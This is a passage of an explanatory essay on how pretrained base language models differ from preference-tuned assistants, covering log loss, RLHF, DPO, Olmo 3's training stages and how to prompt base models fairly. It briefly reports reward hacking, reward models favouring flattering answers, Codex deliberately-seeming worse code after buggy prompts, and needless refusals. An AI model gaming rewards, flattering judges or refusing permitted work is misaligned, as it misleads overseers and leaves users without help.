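# Why a language model that predicts text well may be less useful than one tuned to human preferences, and what the tuning costs

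## What base models and preference-tuned models are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous body of web pages, articles, books and computer code to predict each next piece of text from what comes before it, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It usually includes preference tuning, which is training on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. ChatGPT and its competitors are tuned in this way, and few of their users have ever used a base model.

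Better prediction does not always make a language model more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. Tuning also has drawbacks. To see where the gains and drawbacks could come from, one needs to know what each stage of training optimises.

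### Tokens, log loss and temperature

Language models handle text as tokens. A token is a word or a part of one: "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Pretraining consists of next-token prediction, repeated over the whole body of text, and the score for it is the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

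log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually follow, its log loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, where lower is better. It would get the same loss by dividing its probability evenly among four tokens each time, including the correct one. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, so predicting a misspelling that appears in the text counts as much as predicting the decisive step of a proof.

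Log loss is nonetheless a good guide to what a model has learned. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team evaluated its small trial models with a measure closely related to log loss, the negative log probability of the correct answer to a test question divided by the answer's length in bytes. Models of that size often score no better than chance on the tests, but the probability they give to the correct answer already shows which of two batches of training data is better.

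To turn a model's probabilities into text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 100 per cent. Many programs also exclude very unlikely tokens, using a method called top-p sampling. Ettinger and colleagues tested their tuned models on most tasks at a temperature of 0.6, keeping only the most likely tokens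 that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, but sampled at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off during reinforcement learning. The same network can therefore produce predictable or erratic text depending on these settings, which are not part of the network.

A base model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, which may not be an answer even if the prompt is a question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the example of a base model that follows one quiz question with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data usually come in lists.

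### From demonstrations to preferences

The standard fix for this goes back to InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made from GPT-3 in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some their own and some typed by customers into OpenAI's interface, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the results, about 13,000 prompts in all. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for a recent recipe. The one usual difference, according to *WildTrace* (2026), is that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, while the prompt serves as context. The model therefore still predicts text after SFT, though now the text is a careful contractor's answers rather than the internet, and its objective doesn't change until the preference stage.

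Even so, the two objectives already diverged slightly during SFT. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, judging by the loss on held-out examples. They still trained for 16 passes, because the extra passes improved both the human ratings and the scores from the reward model, which they built in their second step.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It learns from comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and which carry something that demonstrations lack, namely examples of what *not* to write. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so the 33,000 or so prompts of this step produced a good many more comparisons than that. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry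 model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is then:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the two answers score equally, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. This is log loss again, but the model now predicts a person's verdict instead of the next token. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

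In one study, reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors predicted which answer the remaining fifth preferred 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for contractors whose choices were in the training data. Reward models are therefore useful but far from infallible. *What Broke & Why* points out that a reward model is itself a model and can overrate flattering or padded answers.

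The third step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense. The SFT model received about 31,000 further prompts, all from customers and without any human labels. It generated an answer to each, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the network so that high-scoring answers became more probable. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer y after the prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) for the probability under the SFT model it started from. RLHF looks for the π that maximises:

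average of r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

with the average running over prompts and over answers that the model itself generates. The second term, averaged in this way, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. With β at 0.1, say, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model must pay 0.23 points of reward for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate, and it discourages the model from settling on a single high-reward answer.

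This objective has no target text. How likely anyone would have been to write the answer matters only through the penalty, which uses the SFT model as its reference, so the base model has no direct effect. InstructGPT was a slight exception because Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the third step, to recover performance the models had lost on public language tests. The name InstructGPT normally refers to that mixed version.

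A reward model reflects what its human judges were told to value. Ouyang and colleagues say that theirs mostly represented the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. The contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

RLHF is cumbersome. Besides the model in training it needs a separate reward model, and it has to generate fresh answers all the way through. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats the computing bill for the largest InstructGPT model: 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second, kept up for a day) and 60 for the PPO step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes most of that machinery. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact best solution,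 in which the reward of an answer equals β × log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. The preference loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that quantity cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × log[π(preferred) / π_SFT(preferred)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π_SFT(rejected)])

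At the start of training, π and π_SFT are the same, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The procedure uses a fixed set of pairs and needs no separate reward model or sampling.

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences correctly. With finite data, they can produce different models. The DPO loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can decrease while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. *Large Language Models* points out that Rafailov and colleagues tested nothing larger than six billion parameters. This limitation matters much less now that developers use DPO on considerably larger models.

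### Answers that a program can check

Recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is easy to confuse with RLHF. It scores answers with a rule-based checker instead of a reward model learned from human preferences. The checker may test whether the final number matches the known solution, whether the code passes its tests, or whether the reply has the three paragraphs that the user asked for. A common algorithm for this stage, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

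The distinction matters for any comparison with a base model. If a released assistant solves more mathematics problems than its base, the gain may come from training on checked answers, with preference tuning contributing little. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes much of the success of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to verified rewards, but also links their use to reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task properly.

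### The stages in a recent model family

Olmo 3 shows how the pieces fit together today, because its makers released the data, the code and the intermediate models of every stage. Ettinger and colleagues trained base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), then on 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. Post-training split into separate lines. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through the same three stages, with the following numbers of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter models, repeats included:

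| Stage | Training signal | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | next-token loss on example answers | 2.27 million | 2.15 million |
| DPO | a better and a worse answer to one prompt | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | checkers, plus a language model as judge for chat | 105,000 | 172,000 |

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, everything up to the end of base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

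The order is typical but not universal. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the same three stages for the previous generation, and *WildTrace* describes current recipes as combinations of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a clear shift towards combined pipelines in application papers from 2023 to 2025. But Ettinger and colleagues note that some open reasoning models stopped after SFT and another used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning.

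Unlike GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, Olmo 3 Base went through midtraining that deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning. Comparing it with its tuned versions therefore understates the difference between a plain predictor of web text and an assistant.

The "preferences" are also mostly not human votes. For Think, the preferred answer in each pair came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model answers better. Instruct added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Ettinger and colleagues tested what the pairing contributes, using an early 7-billion-parameter Think model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The DPO run could also learn from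 the rejected answers, which next-token loss can use only by imitating them.

The last stage of Olmo 3's training mixes preference with correctness. Checkers graded the mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks, but for general chat a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1, effectively acting as a reward model. The team also dropped the KL penalty, as others have done, and reported no instability or over-optimisation as a result. So the formula for RLHF describes InstructGPT well and underlies DPO, but it does not describe this stage.

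A difference between Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Instruct could come from any of these stages, or from the SFT stage of Think, because Instruct was trained from the SFT version of Think. Researchers can investigate which stage is responsible because the intermediate models are public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, including six from another line, RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. When a developer publishes only the finished assistant, outsiders cannot separate the effects of the stages this way.

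## Why the likeliest continuation is often not the useful answer

Pretraining and preference tuning score a model on different things, so a model can do well on the first without doing well on the second. Pretraining scores a model by its log loss. Suppose a certain question appears in many places on the web, and correct advice follows it in 15 per cent of them. The model with the lowest average log loss in those places gives correct advice a probability of exactly 15 per cent. A lower probability would increase the loss wherever correct advice follows, and a higher one would increase it everywhere else. In general, the average log loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that no model can remove, plus the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so a perfect predictor would reproduce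 the distribution of its training text.

In pretraining data, questions are followed by many kinds of text, not only useful answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory guides to language models, points out that the data includes tutorials, forum threads and transcripts, and that some of these contain direct answers while others contain debates, unfinished questions and quoted mistakes. People also reply to questions with jokes, or with answers to somebody else's problem. A base model may therefore repeat the question, add a second one, or write both sides of a conversation.

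Log loss has no term that favours helpful continuations. Raschka notes that if a user requests a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) with one exact key and no other text, pretraining applies no special penalty when the model ignores the restriction. Rafailov and colleagues give the sharper example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good predictor needs to capture that people believe it, but nobody wants an assistant to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

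If all this is right, lower log loss alone will not cure the problem, because a perfect predictor would have it too.

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT because they considered the usual training objective misaligned. Predicting the next token of a web page, they wrote, is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They also printed some of what the largest GPT-3 wrote when given only an instruction. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more writing assignments in French, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man with an adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. None of them mentioned the frog. This is a reasonable prediction, since a page with one writing exercise often has several.

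The other prompt shows a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients and asks what the list C is for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options and marked none as correct. InstructGPT wrote the frog story and explained the list in prose, though its explanation was not quite correct.

Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make their point, but they did not select the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. This supports the argument better than constant failure would, since a model that never answered might lack the ability. GPT-3 can answer the question, but an answer is only one of the kinds of continuation it produces.

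The unhelpful continuation is not always the worse one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote a mock-Zen dialogue about the flavour of smelly feet, while InstructGPT gave a serious answer that reported the theories of unnamed experts. Someone who writes that question is probably joking, and GPT-3's continuation fits the joke.

### How a reward changes the odds

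The exact solution of the RLHF objective, from which DPO starts, shows what preference tuning does to such a mixture. Fix one prompt. Write base(y) for the probability of a continuation y before tuning and r(y) for its reward, and allow any new probabilities π(y) that add up to one. In this notation the objective is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / base(y)]

Now consider this candidate:

tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

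Here Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[tuned(y) / base(y)] + β log Z. Put the right-hand side in place of r(y) in the objective, and base(y) cancels, which leaves:

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / tuned(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from the candidate, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the candidate is the optimum.

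Tuning multiplies each continuation's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as a Bayesian update in which the old probabilities are the prior, the exponential factor acts as the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same when the reward comes from an automatic checker instead of human preferences.

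An invented example shows the size of the effect. The prompt is a question about a wine stain, and there are only four kinds of continuation. β is 0.5, and the reference model in the formula is a raw base model. The reference is usually the SFT model, but starting from the base model shows the whole change in one step.

| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tuned probability |
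|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| Idle remark | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| Correct advice | 0.15 | 2 | 54.6 | 8.190 | 0.910 |
| Wrong advice | 0.05 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Tuning raises the probability of correct advice from 15 per cent to about 91, and the average reward from 0.25 to 1.82, so the tuned model is far better for someone with a stained tablecloth. But it predicts the original text less well. Half the continuations in that text are further questions, to which the tuned model gives a probability of less than 6 per cent. Counting each continuation as a single item, the log loss rises from 1.14 to 2.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the questions account for about half of the 2.84. The entropy of the model's own output falls from 1.14 to about 0.36 nats, so its answers vary much less. How much predictive accuracy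 and variety real models lose has to be measured, but the direction of both changes in this example follows from the arithmetic.

Lowering the sampling temperature is an easier remedy that also concentrates a model's output, but it favours whatever was already most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the base model in the example would produce another question 68 per cent of the time, and correct advice would fall from 15 per cent to 6, then disappear entirely at temperature 0.

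Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the probability of correct advice from 58 to 99.8 per cent. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring continuation, or spreads it over several if they tie. The penalty prevents this collapse, which Korbak and colleagues stress would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In the wine-stain case, a model that always gave correct advice would earn a reward of 2 and incur a penalty of 0.95, for a net score of 1.05. The optimum in the table earns a slightly lower reward but has a smaller penalty, for a net score of 1.10.

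The formula describes the target of training, though, and training may not reach it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* itself notes that common algorithms such as PPO optimise something that only approximates this objective. Some recent recipes, such as the last stage of Olmo 3, have no KL penalty. For those, the formal optimum is the collapsed one, and how much variety survives depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

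### Letting the prompt do the choosing

Someone who has worked with base models will object that the argument covers only one particular prompt, and the user can change the prompt. If the text ends with "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", the most likely continuation is "Paris", which is also the useful one. A strong predictor could be as useful as anyone wants if each request came inside a document whose natural next passage was a good answer.

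*preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work* describes a finding by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a Python program running its built-in sort function than when it contained only an instruction to sort the list. The text after a plain instruction could just as well show someone sorting the list wrongly.

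But the same essay also describes how hard it was to get economic value out of base models this way. The prompt has to be a document that the model would predict continues with, for instance, a bug-free implementation of exactly the feature one wants, and such documents are rare. How well prompting can work is an empirical question, and a fair comparison with a tuned model has to give the base model a good prompt. But even if prompting works well, the main argument holds, because the useful continuation still has to be selected, and the person who writes the prompt does this case by case.

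SFT can be seen as doing that work once, in advance, because it teaches the model to predict a good answer directly after a plain request. The log loss alone therefore doesn't explain why the likeliest continuation is often not useful. Much also depends on the text the model learns to predict.

### One predictor, many authors

Making the prompt look like a Python session improves the sorting because a prompt carries evidence about where the text comes from, and that evidence changes what is likely to follow. Janus popularized this idea by describing base models as simulators. On this view, the network is a general rule for continuing text, distinct from the characters in its output, who change with the prompt and may be honest or dishonest, expert or hopeless. It then makes little sense to ask whether a base model itself is truthful, since truthfulness belongs to the characters.

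Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *two problems with simulators as a frame* that the word "simulation" is misleading. It suggests that the model runs one particular version of events, whereas its next-token probabilities average over every author, publication and date the text so far could have come from. His example is the opening of a New York news report about a sighting of the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that one OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the passage coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even then, the model could not have identified which of the newspaper's writers was responsible.

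In the comments on the post, defenders replied that they had always understood the term to mean a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the prompt gets longer. One added that talk of "prediction" can also confuse people, by leading them to ask whether GPT is an agent that just wants to minimise its predictive loss. Greenblatt largely accepted that the disagreement was about words. Both sides agree that a base model's continuation reflects a weighted mixture of possible authors.

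Greenblatt's second point is stronger, because it limits the argument from the perfect predictor. A model can predict well and still generate badly. For example, an otherwise good model might give a 1 per cent probability, at every step, to a marker that never occurs in real text, and produce nothing but that marker once it has appeared. On real text, this defect would add only 0.01 nats per token to the loss (the post misprints this as 0.101), which would be easy to overlook. Yet a generated passage of 1,000 tokens would contain the marker with a probability of 99.996 per cent. A similar defect may explain why base models get stuck repeating a phrase, though Greenblatt is unsure. Whatever the cause, these endless loops are useless continuations that don't look like a faithful reflection of internet text, although GPT-3's extra writing assignments do.

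### Prompts with mistakes in them

Because a language model learns from both careful and careless authors, a user's mistakes can lead it to predict more mistakes. Suppose a model is completing a program whose author is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful programmers put a bug in 5 per cent of their lines and careless ones in 40 per cent. Before seeing any code, the model should predict a 22.5 per cent chance of a bug in the next line. If that line is buggy, the chance that the author is careless rises to 89 per cent, and the model should predict a 36 per cent chance of a bug in the following line. A weaker model that could not tell the buggy line from a sound one would stay at 22.5 per cent, so it would write better code despite being worse at prediction.

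*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. This model shares only its name with the coding agent that OpenAI launched in 2025. The paper reported that Codex tended to write worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, which was wider for larger models.

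The paper treats this as a failure of alignment rather than a lack of skill. It defines a model as misaligned if the model produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations where users want A from those where they want B. Codex showed the first ability by writing better code when given better prompts. For the second, the paper assumes that a little further training could easily teach the model to detect an instruction to write correct code.

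The paper considers another possible explanation, that the buggy prompts were so unlike the training data that they confused the model. If so, the model could not have done better, and the result would not be evidence about its aims. A fair reply is that GitHub is full of poor code and that the bugs were of common kinds, such as loops that run one step too far and single-character typos. The fact that the gap grows with model size also fits imitation somewhat better, since larger models should be harder to confuse.

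Later tests are less clear than they look. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to short programming problems, changed one operator to its opposite (such as a plus to a minus), cut the program off after the change and let models finish it. A CodeGen model with two billion parameters wrote programs that passed their tests 54.9 per cent of the time when given the original opening lines, 9.3 per cent when given no opening lines, and 3.1 per cent when given the altered ones.

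However, the fall from 54.9 to 3.1 does not measure imitation. The wrong operator stays in the program, and the model has to work around it with whatever it adds, which Dinh and colleagues admit can be difficult or even impossible. Even an excellent programmer would score lower if they could only append lines. One of the repairs they tried is more revealing. They used a language model to score each line by how much less likely its actual tokens were than the tokens the model rated most likely, had a second model rewrite the worst line, and only then ran the completion. The pass rate rose to 24.9 per cent. Evidently a model's probabilities already contain a signal that something is wrong with the line, but plain continuation does not use it.

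Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested whether models repeat bugs picked up from their training data. They collected 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects, each with its later correction, and gave seven models the code that came before the faulty line. On average, a model's next line matched or resembled the corrected version 151 times and the buggy version 149 times. Of the buggy completions, 44 per cent were identical to the historical mistake, rising to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. The near tie between 151 and 149 deserves some caution, because such fragments do not run and the comparison therefore rests on the similarity of single lines. The exact copies are less open to this doubt. In the projects' revision histories, the faulty line is one of the continuations that actually followed the given code.

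GPT-4o is a tuned model, so its 83 per cent suggests that tuning doesn't always stop a model from imitating unhelpful text. Tuning shifts probability towards answers that score well, but a judge who compares two plausible lines of Java may never notice the one that failed in 2012. When a good and a bad continuation get the same reward, the formula leaves the base model's odds between them unchanged. In the wine-stain table, for example, further questions and idle remarks both had a reward of 0 and kept their ratio of five to three.

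### Where the ability comes from

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it can do little for a continuation that the base model almost never produces. If correct advice about the stain had started at one in ten thousand instead of 15 per cent, the same reward would have raised it to about half of one per cent. In this idealised picture, the base model must already have the skill, and the reward determines how often it appears. Raschka makes much the same distinction between capability, which comes largely from pretraining, and the policy by which a model responds to users. He adds that the stages overlap, since pretraining text can contain instructions and fine-tuning can teach new facts.

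Unlike the formula, real training adjusts weights that all prompts share, so training on one kind of request can improve responses to another. French and computer code made up a tiny part of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, yet the model wrote the frog story and explained the list. It knew French from pretraining, since it can hardly have learned the language from so few examples, and its tendency to follow instructions carried over from fine-tuning on other requests. The transfer was imperfect, as Ouyang and colleagues found that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

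Learning to predict text gives a model most of its ability, but whoever assigns the rewards decides what that ability is used for. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. Training may fail to reach the target distribution, or it may reach a bad target. The wine-stain example illustrates the second if the judges cannot tell good advice from bad. If they swapped the two rewards, so that wrong advice earned 2 and correct advice −1, and nothing else changed, the tuned model would give wrong advice 77 per cent of the time and correct advice less than 1 per cent.

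## How to prompt a base model for a fair comparison

A tuned model will normally answer a bare question. A base model may continue the text with something other than an answer, so a low score may be weak evidence that it didn't know the answer. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85 to 71 per cent.

### Building the prompt

In the wine stain example from the previous section, the bad prompt is the question alone: "How do I get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth?" A better prompt joins the first four rows of the table, from top to bottom, into a single text for the model to continue.

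| Part | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "This page answers household questions. Every answer is correct, direct and at most three sentences long." | Makes careful authors more likely |
| Worked example | "Question: How do I get candle wax off a wooden table? Answer: Let the wax harden, lift it off with a plastic card and wipe the spot with a soft cloth." | Shows the length and tone |
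| Worked example | "Question: Why has my dough not risen? Answer: The yeast may be dead. Stir some into warm water with a little sugar, and replace it if no foam appears." | Shows that the topic can change while the form stays the same |
| Real question | "Question: How do I get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth? Answer:" | Makes an answer the natural next text |
| Stop rule | (not part of the prompt) End the output when the model writes "Question:" | Removes whatever follows the answer |

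The examples make the stop rule necessary. When a prompt contains two answered questions followed by a third, a model that predicts text well will probably answer the third and then write a fourth question. A judge who saw that extra text would mark the answer down.

Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. At temperature 0 and with a penalty on repeated tokens, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples. Three carefully written examples raised this only to 7.00. The base model's score was sensitive to the temperature, while its tuned version did about equally well at every setting. Running both at a temperature of 1 therefore favours the tuned model,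 even though the settings are identical.

Researchers should choose the examples using different questions from those in the final test. Zhao and colleagues searched 100 candidates for additional examples that raised the MT-Bench score, and increased Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81. The same prompt raised the model's win rate on another test, AlpacaEval 2.0, only from 7.28 to 8.19 per cent.

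### How little it takes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, into assistants using only a prompt. It contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, which two of the researchers had written without much planning before any of the tests existed. The program stopped the output at "Human:", which marked the user's lines. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, but never had to refuse a dangerous request. The larger models still did better with the prompt on a set of comparisons about harmlessness. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to do somewhat worse with human judges. The team left out models with no prompt because these would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place.

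A prompt of that length uses up space and computation on every request. Askell and colleagues therefore also tried context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to predict without the prompt what the original predicts with it. Write C for the prompt, X for other text from a large corpus, p₀ for the original model and p for the copy:

loss = KL divergence of p(X) from p₀(X | C)

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if the prompt were in its context, which ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would not do. Suppose the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list will predict 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on it will not immediately predict 64. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt itself. Judges preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53 per cent of the time. The distilled model had not learned from human votes,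 but it was no longer a base model in any useful sense.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning instead of prompting, but with very little data. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers, three quarters of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and did no preference tuning. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65 per cent of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43 per cent against the GPT-4 of April 2023. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 per cent.

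This led Zhou and colleagues to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. As this later training went on, their model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text, but its answers improved. Ouyang and colleagues had also seen prediction and answer quality diverge during training.

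LIMA supports the hypothesis only indirectly, since a small dataset could in principle teach more than style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens it ranked lowest were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words of apology and refusal. They were more common near the start of an answer.

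The 77.7 per cent figure makes the base model look better than it is, because the model is always continuing text that the tuned model wrote. Lin and colleagues note that an untuned model can fluently give the right answer if the reply already begins "Thank you for asking! The". A shifted token may also affect everything after it. "Cannot" often shifts, and whether it appears near the start can determine whether the user gets an answer.

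Their second test avoids this problem because the base model writes the whole answer. URIAL is a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three examples in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with only a simple question template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of its official chat version. Mistral-7B with URIAL also beat its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47.

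Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 when the examples had plain, short answers, so much of URIAL's success comes from how its examples are written. They were written to resemble what people already liked in tuned models. URIAL is therefore a good test of whether a base model can do what a tuned one does, but we can't infer much from it about what base models would produce if preference tuning didn't exist.

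Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the answers in LIMA's dataset, which had grown to 1,030 examples, and left the place of each question blank. A language model compared the responses with those of the same base model tuned on full question-and-answer pairs, with an adjustment for length. The answers-only model won 43.3 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4 per cent against the same fully tuned model, but the test was unfair to it because it received only the request inside chat-style markers, with no examples.

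Training on answers works because the base model can already match them to questions. Llama-2-7B assigned the correct answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction in 80.4 per cent of cases, compared with 77.4 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning. Both answers may still be much less likely than another question or an idle remark, so training that makes answers in general more likely is enough to make the model produce the right one. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL's three examples and 6.83 with only their answers, but 5.69 when each answer followed the wrong question.

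Training a model on answers of the wrong kind can still help it respond to general requests. Hewitt and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B won 22.9 per cent of comparisons on such requests after training only on poems, and 23.7 per cent after training only on school mathematics problems. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which replied to almost everything with more chess and won 2.1 per cent.

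Agreement on most tokens doesn't prove that the remaining changes are simple. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, and it could still be very hard to say which of the others to change, and how. So they tried to write the changes by hand. At every step they multiplied the base model's probabilities by factors from three rules, none of which takes the content of the question into account:

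- The longer the answer, the more likely the end marker becomes.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change in probability. "I" and "should", for instance, become less likely because the base model often used them to refuse requests wrongly.
- Any token already in the answer becomes less likely.

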